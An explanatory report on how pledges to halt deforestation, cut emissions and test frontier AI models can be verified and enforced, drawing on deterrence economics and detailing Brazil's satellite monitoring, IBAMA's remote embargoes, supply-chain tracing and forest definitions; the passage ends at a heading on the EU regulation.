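# Verifying commitments on deforestation, emissions and frontier AI safety

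## What makes a pledge verifiable, and how verification differs from enforcement

A commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by a government or company to reach an outcome or follow a practice. Countries have pledged to stop losing forest and to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, and companies that build the most capable AI models have pledged to test them for dangerous abilities. A pledge is legally binding only if its text makes it so, and many of these pledges are voluntary. Verification means gathering evidence to judge whether the pledger kept the commitment, and enforcement means penalizing a pledger that broke it.

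Verifying a pledge often doesn't lead to enforcement, whereas in a working legal system the evidence that convicts a polluter also leads to the fine. Anyone with an internet connection can see a country's forest shrinking on satellite images, yet nobody may have the power to penalize it. Pledges also vary a great deal in observability, meaning how well someone independent of the pledger can see whether the pledge was kept. Satellites record forest loss, but emitters mostly calculate their own emissions, and AI developers do most of their safety work where outsiders can't see it.

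### Forests, climate and AI

In the Glasgow Leaders' Declaration on Forests and Land Use, made at the 2021 UN climate conference, more than 140 leaders promised to "halt and reverse forest loss and land degradation by 2030". *Glasgow Declaration on Forests and Land-use* (Hoppe and Scheewel, 2026), a review for the NewClimate Institute, reports that 143 national governments and the European Union now back the declaration and that they have about 90% of the world's forests. It also found that global deforestation was no lower than in 2021. Companies and investors at Glasgow pledged to reduce forest loss in their supply chains and financial portfolios, according to the World Resources Institute (WRI). Many firms that trade soy, beef or palm oil also have a no-deforestation policy, typically a promise not to buy from land that farmers cleared after a stated date.

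The main climate pledges are made under the Paris Agreement, which governments adopted in 2015 to hold global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country sets its own target in a national climate plan, which it renews every five years. Countries are legally bound to submit a plan and report their emissions, but not to hit their targets, and the agreement's compliance committee cannot punish them. Thousands of companies have also set targets for their own emissions, mostly voluntarily, and often aim for "net zero" by around the middle of the century.

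AI pledges are newer and come mainly from a series of summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration about the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models (UK government, 2023). In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, to "not develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not contain. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (UK government, 2024) lists them. The Paris summit of February 2025 shifted towards access and sustainability. Its statement drew 61 countries, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, but the UK and the US refused to sign. A year later in New Delhi, 88 countries and international organisations, including the US and China, adopted a nonbinding declaration. Nolan's *India's AI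 Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), in Fortune, reported that companies there made two voluntary commitments, to publish data on how people use their systems and to test them in more languages. One campaigner told Nolan that the risks delegates discussed in the corridors, including loss of control, never reached the official outcome.

### From a promise to a consequence

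A broken pledge has consequences only if five things are in place: a defined standard, independent observation, attribution, a judgement of breach, and a penalty. The penalty is enforcement, and the other four are either part of verification or make it possible.

Many pledges lack a clear standard for compliance. The Glasgow text leaves open whether "forest loss" means gross loss, which counts every hectare that disappears, or net loss, which subtracts new growth. Suppose a country fells 100,000 hectares of natural forest and plants 100,000 hectares of eucalyptus. Its gross loss is 100,000 hectares and its net loss is zero, and satellite data can't show which figure the signatories meant. Mongabay (2021), an environmental news outlet, warned that a country could claim "net zero deforestation" by turning natural forest into plantations. Hoppe and Scheewel report that an Indonesian official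 called the commitment "unfair" and said the country would aim for no net loss instead of a complete stop. Colombia's climate plan has a target that is much easier to check, 50,000 hectares of deforestation a year by 2030, though that is not zero. The New Delhi declaration is vaguer than the Glasgow text. In a draft from the week before the summit, which circulated as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), participants mostly "take note of" voluntary charters, platforms and playbooks, an undertaking that seems hard to breach.

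Observation is independent only if someone other than the pledger can collect the evidence. A company's report about itself may be honest, but an outsider who has only that report cannot check whether it is.

Attribution connects the observed event to the party that made the pledge. This is usually easy for a national forest pledge, because the clearing lies inside a country's borders. For a company it can be the hardest part, because an image gives the coordinates of a clearing but doesn't show which farm, slaughterhouse and supermarket are linked to it. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of the economics of enforcement, argues that attribution also affects who should enforce a rule. Private lawsuits are enough when victims know who harmed them, but society may need public investigators when they don't, as with many breaches of environmental and safety rules.

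Somebody then has to compare the evidence with the standard and declare a breach. Strictly speaking, no country can break a promise for 2030 before 2030, so until then critics can only call it off track. It also matters who has the authority to judge. A partnership of governments coordinates work on the Glasgow goal, but it has only 39 members, not including Indonesia, while the declaration has 143 national signatories. Research groups publish their own verdicts, but no signatory has to accept them.

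The penalty for breaking a pledge can be a fine, a ban on selling the goods, a lost customer, higher borrowing costs or embarrassment, as long as the pledger wants to avoid it.

### Outcomes and conduct

Pledges can concern outcomes, such as hectares of forest or tonnes of carbon dioxide, or conduct, such as running a test before release or keeping a safeguard in place. Polinsky and Shavell draw a parallel distinction for legal sanctions. A regulator can punish a firm for storing chemicals in a substandard tank, or punish it only if the tank ruptures. Either approach can deter in principle, and the choice depends largely on whether the conduct or the harm is easier to establish. Inspecting a ship's tanks may be simpler than identifying which ship leaked oil, whereas a driver who causes a crash is easier to catch than one who merely speeds.

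With forests, the outcome is usually easier to see than the conduct. Frontier AI pledges are hard to verify by either one. The conduct takes place inside the company, and the outcome that most worries people is a rare disaster, so a year without one is weak evidence that the developer was careful.

The economist Bengt Holmström explained in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) why it matters whether an outsider can observe an action or only its result. In his model, the result depends on both the agent's action and luck. A principal who could observe the action would simply penalise the wrong one, but a principal who sees only the result has to reward good results and punish bad ones, which makes the agent answerable for luck as well as effort. If the agent dislikes risk, this leaves both sides worse off than they would be with full observation. Pledges about outcomes have the same defect,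 since a government may police its forests well and still lose them to fire in a drought, and a manufacturer's emissions can fall in a recession without any effort to cut them.

Additional evidence can separate effort from luck. One of Holmström's examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The contract improves if the owner can find out whether the repairman looked after the part that failed, because it can then treat the two kinds of breakdown differently. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives the general rule that an extra signal is valuable if and only if it carries additional information about what the agent did. In an insurance example from the lecture, precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, so the size of the loss is useless for judging the householder's care, however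 exactly the insurer measures it.

The rule helps identify which evidence about a pledge is worth having. An outsider learns little from a developer's announcement that its model passed a safety test if a developer that had skipped the test could publish the same words. A dated log or a witness is better evidence. Holmström proved that any informative signal, however noisy, has positive value if it costs nothing to obtain and use. He also observed that even a very low chance of a random check keeps the agent honest if the check reveals the action exactly and penalties can be severe. Both results assume a contract that ties the agent's pay to the evidence, which few voluntary pledges have.

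Harm can still occur when a pledger keeps a conduct pledge to the letter, so whoever writes the pledge has to know in advance which conduct is adequate. Polinsky and Shavell add that a standard of care does not limit how much people engage in an activity, so careful drivers who never pay for accidents will drive too many miles. By the same logic, a promise to test every model does not limit how many models a company builds.

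### When keeping a pledge pays

Analyses of penalties usually start from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), which treats offending as an ordinary choice. In this model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere, and raising either the probability of conviction or the punishment makes the offence less attractive.

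A small version of the model is enough for pledges. Let *g* be what a pledger gains from a breach. If it breaches, it pays a penalty *F* with probability *p*. Enforcers make mistakes, so a pledger that keeps its word also pays *F*, with probability *q*. On average a breach is then worth *g* − *pF*, and compliance is worth −*qF*. A pledger that weighs only these averages complies when −*qF* is at least *g* − *pF*, which rearranges to

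(*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ *g*

If the gain is 10 and the penalty 50, *p* − *q* must reach 0.2.

Every step before the penalty affects *p*. If observers notice nine breaches in ten, investigators can trace half of those to a pledger, and half of the traced cases end in a finding of breach and a penalty, then *p* is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.225. With no false positives, the expected penalty is 11.25, just enough to deter a breach. If investigators can trace only two in five of the breaches noticed, the expected penalty falls to 9 and breaching becomes worthwhile, even though satellite detection is as good as before.

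The table keeps *g* at 10 and varies the rest.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *F* | (*p* − *q*)*F* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate detection, few false positives | 0.30 | 0.05 | 50 | 12.5 | complies |
| Same detection, more false positives | 0.30 | 0.15 | 50 | 7.5 | breaches |
| More detection, many more false positives | 0.50 | 0.35 | 50 | 7.5 | breaches |
| Perfect observation, no penalty | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | breaches |
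| Poor detection, heavy penalty | 0.06 | 0.01 | 200 | 10 | complies |

If *F* is zero, the left side of the inequality is zero for any *p* and *q*, so even a perfect monitoring system would document every breach without preventing any.

False positives weaken deterrence by narrowing the difference between the expected penalties for complying and for breaching. If an enforcer is nearly as likely to punish the innocent as the guilty, the threat of punishment gives little reason to comply. Polinsky and Shavell credit this result to Ivan Png, who showed in 1986 that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both weaken deterrence. The third row of the table is no better than the second for this reason, since the enforcer catches far more breaches but mostly by accusing more signatories, whether or not they complied. Wrongful convictions also discourage people from taking up useful activities.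 That effect could be serious for voluntary pledges because it is so easy not to sign. With *q* at 0.15 and *F* at 50, a signatory that intends to comply fully still expects to lose 7.5 by signing.

The last row, where a heavy penalty makes up for poor detection, is Becker's best-known result. For offenders who are indifferent to risk, only the product of probability and punishment matters, and since catching people is expensive, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them very hard. But a fine cannot take more than the offender has, and Becker noted that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when the punishment is extreme. He also cited studies of seven felonies in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the sentence. It is unclear whether this holds for governments. The larger difficulty with a voluntary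 pledge is that no authority sets the penalty, *F*, which depends on how customers, investors, voters or other governments choose to respond.

Observation and penalty are not quite independent. Holmström noted that firms honour unwritten promises to their workers because they worry about their reputation in the labour market. Similarly, if buyers care about forests, publishing the name of a trader that sells goods from cleared land can raise the penalty, *F*, above zero without a regulator. The buyers then do the enforcing, so *F* doesn't change if they don't respond.

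*g* is not fixed either. Governments keep some promises because they already wanted to do what they promised, and some treaty scholars think this explains most compliance. Since 2021, several Glasgow signatories have cut deforestation sharply while a smaller number have let it rise. Hoppe and Scheewel attribute this split largely to the policies and governments in place. Colombia signed under President Iván Duque and achieved its large reduction under his successor, Gustavo Petro. The declaration carried no penalty under either president, so in the model's terms, it is more likely that *g* changed.

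## Satellite monitoring of the Brazilian Amazon

Brazil has pledged to end deforestation in the Amazon by 2030. The pledge carries no penalty, but most people who clear the forest are breaking Brazilian law, and the state can punish them. A landowner in the Amazon may clear at most 20% of a property, and only with a permit. Clearing public land that the government has not assigned to any use is always illegal. According to Mongabay, around 90% of clearing is illegal.

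Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) monitors the forest by satellite, and the federal environmental agency, IBAMA, punishes illegal clearing. Between 2019 and 2022, INPE kept monitoring but the government stopped imposing sanctions based on satellite images, so Brazil offers some evidence of what monitoring achieves without enforcement.

### How INPE sees a clearing

INPE has run its annual survey, PRODES, since 1988. Each survey produces one figure for the Legal Amazon, an administrative region of nine states, for the year from August to July. Analysts compare dry-season images, which have the least cloud, with a map of all land that earlier surveys recorded as deforested. They outline the new clearings, and INPE adds up the areas. For most of the series the images came from Landsat satellites, with pixels 20 to 30 metres across. INPE now uses two European satellite systems,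 Sentinel-2 for optical images and Sentinel-1 for radar.

PRODES measures gross loss of primary forest. INPE keeps every recorded clearing on its map permanently, so it doesn't subtract regrowth or count the clearing of regrown forest.

Analysts map clearings larger than 1 hectare, but INPE counts only those above 6.25 hectares in the annual rate, to keep it comparable with 1988. The first estimate usually comes out in October. INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025) gives an estimate of 5,796 square kilometres, based on the 282 of the region's ​516 image tiles that analysts had examined by then. Those tiles were chosen to cover at least 90% of the previous year's clearing and at least 90% of the current year's alerts. INPE also recalculated the estimate 3,000 times from random subsets of the 282 tiles. The results ranged from 4,738 to 6,929 square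 kilometres, with a median of 5,811.

INPE publishes the final deforestation figure once analysts have finished all the tiles. For 2024 it was 6,518 square kilometres, 3.66% above the first estimate, according to INPE's *A taxa consolidada de desmatamento para os nove estados da Amazônia Legal* (2025).

An annual survey is too slow to catch deforestation in progress, so in 2004 INPE launched DETER, an alert system built for IBAMA. *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019) describes the early version, which used a sensor that passed over the whole region every day but had 250-metre pixels, each covering 6.25 hectares. Software and analysts compared images of the same place from two dates and recorded the coordinates of any forest loss. INPE sent IBAMA these alerts every two weeks at first, and every weekday from 2011. It has since switched DETER to sharper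 images, with pixels of roughly 60 metres.

| | PRODES | DETER |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Annual measure of clearing | Alerts for inspectors |
| Images | Sentinel-2 optical, Sentinel-1 radar | Coarser optical images, taken more often |
| Smallest clearing | 1 hectare mapped, 6.25 hectares counted | About 3 hectares |
| Delay | About three months for the estimate, up to a year for the final figure | Days, or longer under cloud |
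| Forest degradation | Only once the canopy has gone | Recorded separately from clearing |

DETER issues alerts quickly but misses some deforestation. Its alerts for the year to July 2026 totalled 2,874 square kilometres (Brandão 2026, *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai 36,87% no último ano*), while the first PRODES estimate for the same period was 3,335 square kilometres.

The published accuracy of PRODES is high, but the evidence is narrow. IBAMA cites an overall accuracy of 94.5% in a technical note attached to the Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima's *Ofício nº 32/2026/MMA* (2026), the environment ministry's reply to a Senate committee. That figure is for the state of Mato Grosso in 2014, before INPE had the Sentinel images. The note also gives an omission error of 7%, for clearing that analysts missed, and an inclusion error of 1.5%, for land wrongly mapped as cleared. Neither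 error rate covers mistakes about who cleared the land or whether they had a permit.

Cloud used to cause the largest gap in monitoring. Between 2000 and 2024, an average of 266,165 square kilometres a year, more than the area of the United Kingdom, went unobserved in PRODES. Radar works through cloud, and since 2024 INPE has been able to see all of its priority tiles. Cloud still obscures DETER's optical images. *Configuration Assessment of Deter-RT* (Reis, Doblas and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated radar version that could reduce this problem.

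Degradation is the more serious omission today. Fire, drought and selective logging can remove much of a forest's carbon and wildlife but leave enough canopy to keep it out of the PRODES rate. *Beyond the reporting of disturbed areas* (2026) used DETER data and found a 271% rise in the degradation rate in 2024, mostly from burn scars, although there was no significant trend over the whole series. The PRODES rate fell by 28% in the same year, so anyone relying on that figure alone would have missed the increase in degradation.

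### From an alert to an embargo

Originally, alerts only told inspectors where to go. Speed mattered because the most painful penalties depend on catching people at work. An inspector who finds a tractor in a fresh clearing can seize or destroy it, but owners rarely leave expensive machines behind when the job is done.

Since 2016 IBAMA has also issued embargoes remotely, without a site visit, to bar commercial use of illegally cleared land. DETER may detect a clearing of 125 hectares, about the average size of an embargoed area, within days. Mongabay describes embargoes that follow directly from such alerts, but IBAMA told the Senate in a note that it relies on the more exact outlines from PRODES, which can arrive months later.

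An officer then checks the outline against Sinaflor, the federal database of clearing permits, and against state records of permits and existing embargoes. If there is a permit, the case should end there. Otherwise, the officer looks up the land in the rural environmental register, where landholders declare their own boundaries. The land may be registered under one name, several or none. A 2024 decree allows IBAMA to embargo many such areas together before it knows who is responsible for each.

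The embargo takes effect at once and attaches to the land, so a buyer inherits it. The most immediate effect is usually the loss of access to credit. Mongabay reports that banks cannot lend on an embargoed area, but according to IBAMA's note, the effect depends on the size of the infraction, the size of the property and each lender's risk rules. Slaughterhouses and grain traders can also drop the farm as a supplier if they can trace their purchases back to it.

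The landholder can contest the embargo afterwards, in which case IBAMA separates that person's area from the collective order, opens an individual case and hears the defence. IBAMA can also issue a fine, but fines are a weak threat. Wallace Lopes of the federal environmental agents' association told Mongabay that offenders usually pay less than 5% of a fine's value, and many pay nothing because their appeals outlast the legal time limit. Any payment may also take years. The penalty in the deterrence inequality is therefore mostly the embargo and the lost machinery.

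In April 2026, IBAMA's acting president, Jair Schmitt, told Mongabay that the agency issues about 4,000 embargoes a year in the Amazon, covering some 500,000 hectares, and that it issues about half of them remotely. He said an agent in the field averages two embargoes a day at around 50 reais per hectare, while an agent at a desk can issue up to ten at 3.54 reais per hectare. Embargoing a 125-hectare clearing therefore costs roughly 6,250 reais in the field and 440 remotely. The figure of 4,000 may be somewhat high, since Mongabay reported in May that IBAMA issued 3,520 embargoes nationwide from January to September 2025, 60% of them in the Amazon, a rate of fewer than 3,000 a year there. Even so, the saving per hectare is large for an agency that, by Mongabay's April count, has only 750 inspectors for the whole country.

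### What clouds reveal about enforcement

IBAMA sends its inspectors where clearing is worst, so places with many fines tend to have a lot of deforestation. This makes it hard to tell from raw numbers whether enforcement reduces clearing. When Assunção and colleagues ran a simple regression of clearing on enforcement, they found an effect of practically zero.

Researchers have used cloud cover to estimate the effect of enforcement on deforestation. DETER could not issue alerts for land under cloud, so a municipality received fewer inspectors in a cloudy year for reasons unrelated to how much forest people there wanted to clear. Comparing cloudier and clearer years in the same municipality should then isolate the effect of enforcement. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument.

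The study covers 521 Amazon municipalities from 2006 to 2016. There is no public record of where IBAMA deployed its inspectors, so it uses the number of deforestation fines in each municipality and year as a proxy. An inspector who finds an illegal clearing almost always issues a fine, so fines are a fair sign of inspectors' presence even if offenders don't pay them.

The first stage predicts fines from cloud:

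fines in year *t* = β × cloud cover in year *t* + controls

The second relates clearing to the previous year's fines, using only the variation in fines that cloud cover predicts:

log of clearing in year *t* = δ × predicted fines in year *t* − 1 + controls

The lag allows time for news to spread. Both stages account for each municipality's baseline and for region-wide shocks in each year, with controls that include rainfall, temperature and farm prices.

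When cloud cover rose by one standard deviation, fines fell by nearly 25% of their average. In the second stage, the coefficient on fines, δ, was −0.0743, so each additional fine reduced the next year's clearing by about 7%. The paper's headline estimate, that halving monitoring and enforcement raises deforestation by 44%, comes from this coefficient. The average municipality received 9.87 fines a year. Halving that removes about 4.9 fines, and 4.9 × 0.0743 is roughly 0.37. Since the equation is in logarithms, clearing rises by a factor of *e* to the power 0.37, or about 1.44.

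The method works only if clouds affect later clearing solely through enforcement. Clouds bring rain, which changes what farmers do, so the study controls for weather. Clouds could also hide clearing from PRODES, the source of the deforestation data, so the study also controls for the area PRODES could not observe. The result held with other weather datasets, with added controls for protected areas and for the government's list of priority municipalities, and in a sample restricted to the more heavily forested half of the municipalities. Weather could still influence clearing in some way these controls miss.

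Displacement was another worry, since enforcement achieves little if clearing simply moves nearby. Assunção and colleagues repeated the analysis with clearing in the surrounding area as the outcome, defining that area in three ways: municipalities that share a border, the three nearest municipalities, and all those centred within 100 kilometres. In every version, more enforcement in one municipality was associated with less clearing around it, apparently because people nearby concluded that inspectors might come for them too. The test doesn't cover areas outside the region, so it cannot rule out displacement to other parts of Brazil or to neighbouring countries.

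In the study's simulation with no enforcement at all, clearing over the period reached 338,000 square kilometres, almost five times the actual amount. With fines held at the level of the years before DETER, it reached 279,000 square kilometres. These estimates deserve less weight than the 44%, because they apply a relationship estimated from year-to-year changes in cloud cover to a situation in which enforcement collapses everywhere at once.

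*DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023), the peer-reviewed version of the working paper, uses the same instrument and also concludes that monitoring and enforcement reduce clearing. Its abstract does not give the size of the effect or include the working paper's sentence ruling out displacement to neighbouring areas. The 44% figure is therefore best cited as the 2019 estimate.

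The study provides little evidence about remote embargoes. Its data end in 2016, the year IBAMA began issuing them, so the enforcement it measured was mostly carried out in person, by truck and helicopter. The study also could not establish whether clearing fell because offenders feared being caught or because they had lost their machines. If the loss of machines was the main reason, embargoes issued from an office should work less well.

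### Watching without punishing, 2019 to 2022

After Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019, his government shelved the action plan against deforestation that had created DETER. It also halted sanctions for clearing detected by satellite, according to the Associated Press story *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988* (ABC News, 2026). Over his four years in office, clearing rose by about 60%, to a total of more than 45,000 square kilometres.

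INPE recorded all of this as it happened. When Bolsonaro and his ministers attacked the data, the institute's director, the physicist Ricardo Galvão, publicly defended it. The government dismissed him in August 2019. Pesquisa FAPESP (2024), the magazine of a Brazilian research foundation, calls the criticism unfounded. INPE kept publishing its figures after his dismissal, and they are the main evidence against the Bolsonaro government.

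The episode exposes a weakness in Brazil's monitoring because INPE belongs to the government whose pledge it helps to check. However, much of the imagery INPE uses comes from foreign satellites and is free to download. A government that pressured INPE might distort the official rate, but other researchers could map the same clearings and publish the difference.

In terms of the deterrence inequality, detection stayed about as good as before, but the chance that a detected clearing led to a penalty fell. This is fairly strong evidence that monitoring alone does not keep clearing low. It is weaker evidence about the effect of remote embargoes, because the government dropped the rest of the action plan in the same period, so people who wanted land had several reasons to think that nobody would stop them.

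### The record low of 2026

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revived the plan when he returned to office in January 2023. The rate fell to 9,064 square kilometres that year and to 6,518 in 2024. INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026) puts the rate at 3,335 square kilometres for the year to July 2026, the lowest since the series began. INPE's *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica na Amazônia* puts the fall from the year before at 41.8%. The Brazilian Report's *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon hits a record low* (2026) puts the fall since 2022 at 71%. The 2026 figure is a first estimate, but a revision like the one for 2024 would add only about 120 square kilometres.

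Other measurements are consistent with this. DETER's alerts for the same twelve months were the lowest since its current series began in 2016. *Com Lula, Amazônia registra o menor desmatamento em 41 anos* (Brasil de Fato, 2026) reports that 693,000 hectares were cleared in 2025, the lowest figure in a different dataset that starts in 1985.

Ritchie (2026), in *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record*, sees no sign that clearing has moved from the Amazon to the Cerrado, the savanna and woodland to the south and east. The Cerrado lost more vegetation than the Amazon did, but its total fell by 23.8% and was also a record low.

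The share of the fall due to satellites and embargoes is harder to determine. Márcio Astrini of the Climate Observatory, a network of Brazilian environmental groups, gives remote embargoes much of the credit. But at the same time the government proposed barring farms with illegal clearing from bank loans, gave money to municipalities that reduced their losses, funded operations against environmental crime and subsidised credit for sustainable businesses. Its plan also covers protected areas and public forests that have no assigned use. Some private buyers use PRODES data to run their own exclusion schemes.

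Astrini notes that agricultural production and exports set records over the same period, so a slump in farming is unlikely to have caused the fall in deforestation. About four-fifths of Brazil's Amazon is still standing, so a shortage of forest to clear doesn't explain it either. Luck may have played some part, because fire counts were near historic lows in 2026 until early October, and PRODES counts burned forest once the canopy has gone completely.

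State results also suggest that monitoring is only part of the explanation. In 2025 clearing fell in eight of the nine Amazon states but rose by 25% in Mato Grosso, which INPE monitors with the same satellites. Some local difference in prices, politics or enforcement must have outweighed any deterrent effect of the images. The cloud study gives good reason to think that enforcement contributed to the recent decline, but it covers an earlier period and cannot show how much of the decline each factor explains.

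### The bill against remote embargoes

Effective embargoes provoke opposition. In May 2025, politicians and farmers from the state of Pará travelled to Brasília to protest after IBAMA embargoed 544 properties in a single municipality, Altamira. At a hearing in Brazil's Senate, one speaker complained that more than 4,000 properties had been embargoed using satellite photos and that small and medium producers were suffering most.

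Lucio Mosquini, a member of the lower house from the Amazon state of Rondônia, sponsored Bill PL 2564/2025, which would bar environmental agencies from imposing an embargo based on remote detection alone. Mongabay reported in April that IBAMA would first have to notify the accused and let them present a defence. Its report on the vote in May adds that officials would have to go to the site to act immediately.

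The lower house passed the bill on 20 May 2026, but the Senate has yet to vote on it. Some reports, including Mongabay's, wrongly said that Congress had passed it. The last entry in the Senate's official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2564, de 2025* (2025), dates from 18 August 2026, when the justice committee assigned Senator Jaques Wagner to write its report on the bill. The environment committee will consider the bill next. The record also lists a motion of protest from the city council of São José dos Campos, where INPE has its headquarters.

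Mosquini argues that due process requires letting farmers explain themselves before the state blocks their land. The argument has some force, because an embargo can cut off a farm's credit months before anyone hears the owner's side, and the owner may have bought the land after it was cleared. If the 1.5% inclusion error from Mato Grosso applied evenly to 2,000 remote embargoes a year, about 30 would also be mistakenly placed on forest that nobody had cleared. Missing permits and wrong boundaries in a self-declared register would cause more errors, but no published figure shows how many.

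IBAMA replies that an embargo is a precaution to stop the damage, and that guilt is decided later, with a full right of defence. It also says that if it had to identify every offender before acting, clearing would happen far faster than it could respond. Prior notice would be hardest to give on invaded public land, which may have no known occupant. Schmitt told the news outlet Agência Pública that the bill could jeopardise around 70% of the agency's actions in the Amazon.

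Marina Silva, environment minister until April 2026, raised concerns about the safety of inspectors, five of whom were ambushed by about 30 people in March 2025. She compared the bill to a rule that a speeding ticket from a radar camera counts only if an officer hands it to the driver. The comparison works better for detection than for identification, because a camera photographs the number plate, while a satellite image of a clearing doesn't show who is responsible. A faster appeal, with a deadline for IBAMA to rule, would address part of Mosquini's complaint while keeping remote embargoes fast.

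A separate bill, PL 6.531/2025, would set such a deadline, with a harsher consequence for missing it. The Senate approved it on 2 September 2026 and sent it to the lower house (Senado Notícias, *Vai à Câmara projeto que facilita desembargo de área com infração ambiental*, 2026). Agencies would have to tell landholders in the notice of the offence that they can seek a settlement to regularise their land. If the agency failed to respond on the settlement within 60 days, the economic penalties, including the block on rural credit, would lapse (Senado Notícias, *Aprovadas regras que facilitam regularização de áreas rurais embargadas*, 2026). IBAMA has so few staff that it could lose many of its embargoes this way by falling behind on paperwork.

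## Tracing deforestation to companies and the EU deforestation regulation

IBAMA can embargo land before it knows who cleared it, but a no-deforestation policy is a promise by a company, usually a slaughterhouse, trader or supermarket that never owned the land. To show that the company broke its promise, someone has to trace the goods from the cleared land to the company through every sale. Beef can usually be traced back only as far as the farm that sold the animal for slaughter.

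### From the ranch to the exporter

A calf might be born in Pará on pasture that its owner cleared illegally in 2023. The owner could sell it to a fattening farm, which sells it to a slaughterhouse, and an exporter then ships the beef. Cattle that move between properties in Brazil need an animal transit permit, which state agencies issue to control disease. The permit names the two properties and gives the number, sex and age of the animals.

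| Movement | Record | What the slaughterhouse can see |
|---|---|---|
| Birth ranch to fattening farm | Transit permit for the batch | Usually nothing, since it took no part in the sale |
| Fattening farm to slaughterhouse | Transit permit and invoice | The fattening farm, which it can compare with embargo lists and maps of clearing |
| Slaughterhouse to exporter | Invoices and health certificates | Its own plant and production dates, but rarely the birth ranch behind each cut |

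The farm that fattens the cattle is the slaughterhouse's direct supplier, and the ranch where they were born is an indirect one. Brazil's largest meatpackers have promised since 2009 to check their direct suppliers, but they know far less about the indirect ones. An owner with embargoed land can therefore sell calves to a farm with a clean record, and the slaughterhouse will find nothing wrong when it checks that farm.

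Making all the permits public would solve only part of the problem, because each permit covers a batch of animals, not an individual one. Suppose the fattening farm bought 60 calves from a lawful ranch and 40 from the illegal one, then sold 50 animals to each of two slaughterhouses. The permits would show that 40 of the 100 came from illegally cleared land, but either slaughterhouse could have received anywhere from none to all 40. Numbered ear tags would show which slaughterhouse received each of those 40 animals. A federal plan from December 2024 sets a goal of tagging every animal by the end of 2032.

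Soy becomes untraceable to individual farms sooner, because a silo mixes grain from many of them. Some traders keep verified grain separate. Others use mass balance, which lets a trader that buys 100 tonnes of verified soy sell any 100 tonnes from the mixture as verified. The totals match, but a cargo sold as verified may contain none of the verified grain.

### What outsiders can attribute to a company

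Trase, a research project of the Stockholm Environment Institute and the non-profit Global Canopy, estimates how much deforestation is linked to each exporter's purchases. It combines customs and shipping records with production statistics and the locations of silos and slaughterhouses to work out which municipalities probably supplied each exporter. It then divides each municipality's deforestation among the buyers in proportion to what they bought. If farmers in a municipality cleared 1,000 hectares for soy, Trase would attribute 300 hectares to a trader that bought 30% of the crop.

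Such figures help locate a trader's risk and compare traders that buy in different regions, but they cannot prove a breach. Within one municipality, a trader that inspects every farm gets the same 300-hectare estimate as a careless trader with the same purchases, so the estimate cannot be used to tell them apart.

The other public evidence comes from the companies. Global Canopy's annual Forest 500 report grades the 500 companies with the most influence on deforestation. The 2026 edition, Rollscane's *Data shows regulation drives action* (2026), relies solely on what they disclose on their own websites. It classed 19 companies, or 4%, as leaders, up from 16 a year earlier, according to Altiorem's summary (2026). Another 63% had taken partial action and 33% were laggards. Mongabay's *EUDR is starting to steer company actions despite slow progress* (2026) reported that 24 companies have never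 published a deforestation commitment and 14 backtracked on theirs in 2025.

Qahwa World's *Coffee Sector Lags on Deforestation Commitments, Forest 500 Finds* reports that 47% of companies have a public commitment for coffee, but only 18% have public evidence of a traceability system. If both figures are percentages of the same group of companies, at most about two in five of those with a commitment publish such evidence. Evidence of traceability is also weaker than evidence of compliance, since a company can know exactly where its coffee grew and still buy from cleared land. Some companies, however, may do more than they publish.

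### Which clearings count

Tracing a product all the way to its source can show whether a company kept its pledge only if the pledge defines which clearings break it, and cut-off dates vary. Under the Amazon Soy Moratorium, traders agreed not to buy soy grown on Amazon land cleared after July 2008. The EU regulation's cut-off is 31 December 2020, so soy from an Amazon field cleared in 2015 would violate the moratorium but meet the EU cut-off.

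Whether forest was cleared legally is a separate test from whether a crop is deforestation-free. The EU will not accept a crop grown on Brazilian land deforested in 2022, even if the farmer cleared it legally with a valid permit. Great Britain plans to start with a rule that would allow such a crop. In *The UK's approach to deforestation regulations* (2026), Defra, the British environment department, proposes that businesses with a turnover above £1 million check that their goods comply with local law. Defra expects the legislation in 2027 and intends to move to a deforestation-free standard "in due course".

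Definitions of forest differ too. Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2026) explain in *GFC2020* that the EU defines a forest as more than half a hectare of land with trees taller than 5 metres and canopy cover of more than 10%, or with trees that can reach those thresholds. Land mainly in agricultural or urban use doesn't qualify, however many trees it has. Côte d'Ivoire and Cameroon require 30% tree cover, so land with 20% can count as forest under the EU's definition but not under theirs.

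The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) uses the same thresholds as the EU to define forest, but it counts rubber plantations as forest because growers can harvest the wood. Van Noordwijk, Dewi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond imperfect maps* that no rubber causes deforestation under the FAO definition. The EU treats rubber as a crop, so replacing natural forest with rubber trees counts as deforestation. In Brazil's Cerrado, much of the natural vegetation is too low or too sparse to be forest under the EU definition, so soy from newly cleared savanna can comply with the EU regulation if the clearing was legal.

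Eight major global datasets agree only 26% of the time on where forest is, partly because they use different thresholds for canopy cover (Scientific Frontline, *New study reveals major gaps in global forest maps*, 2026).

### How the EU regulation works

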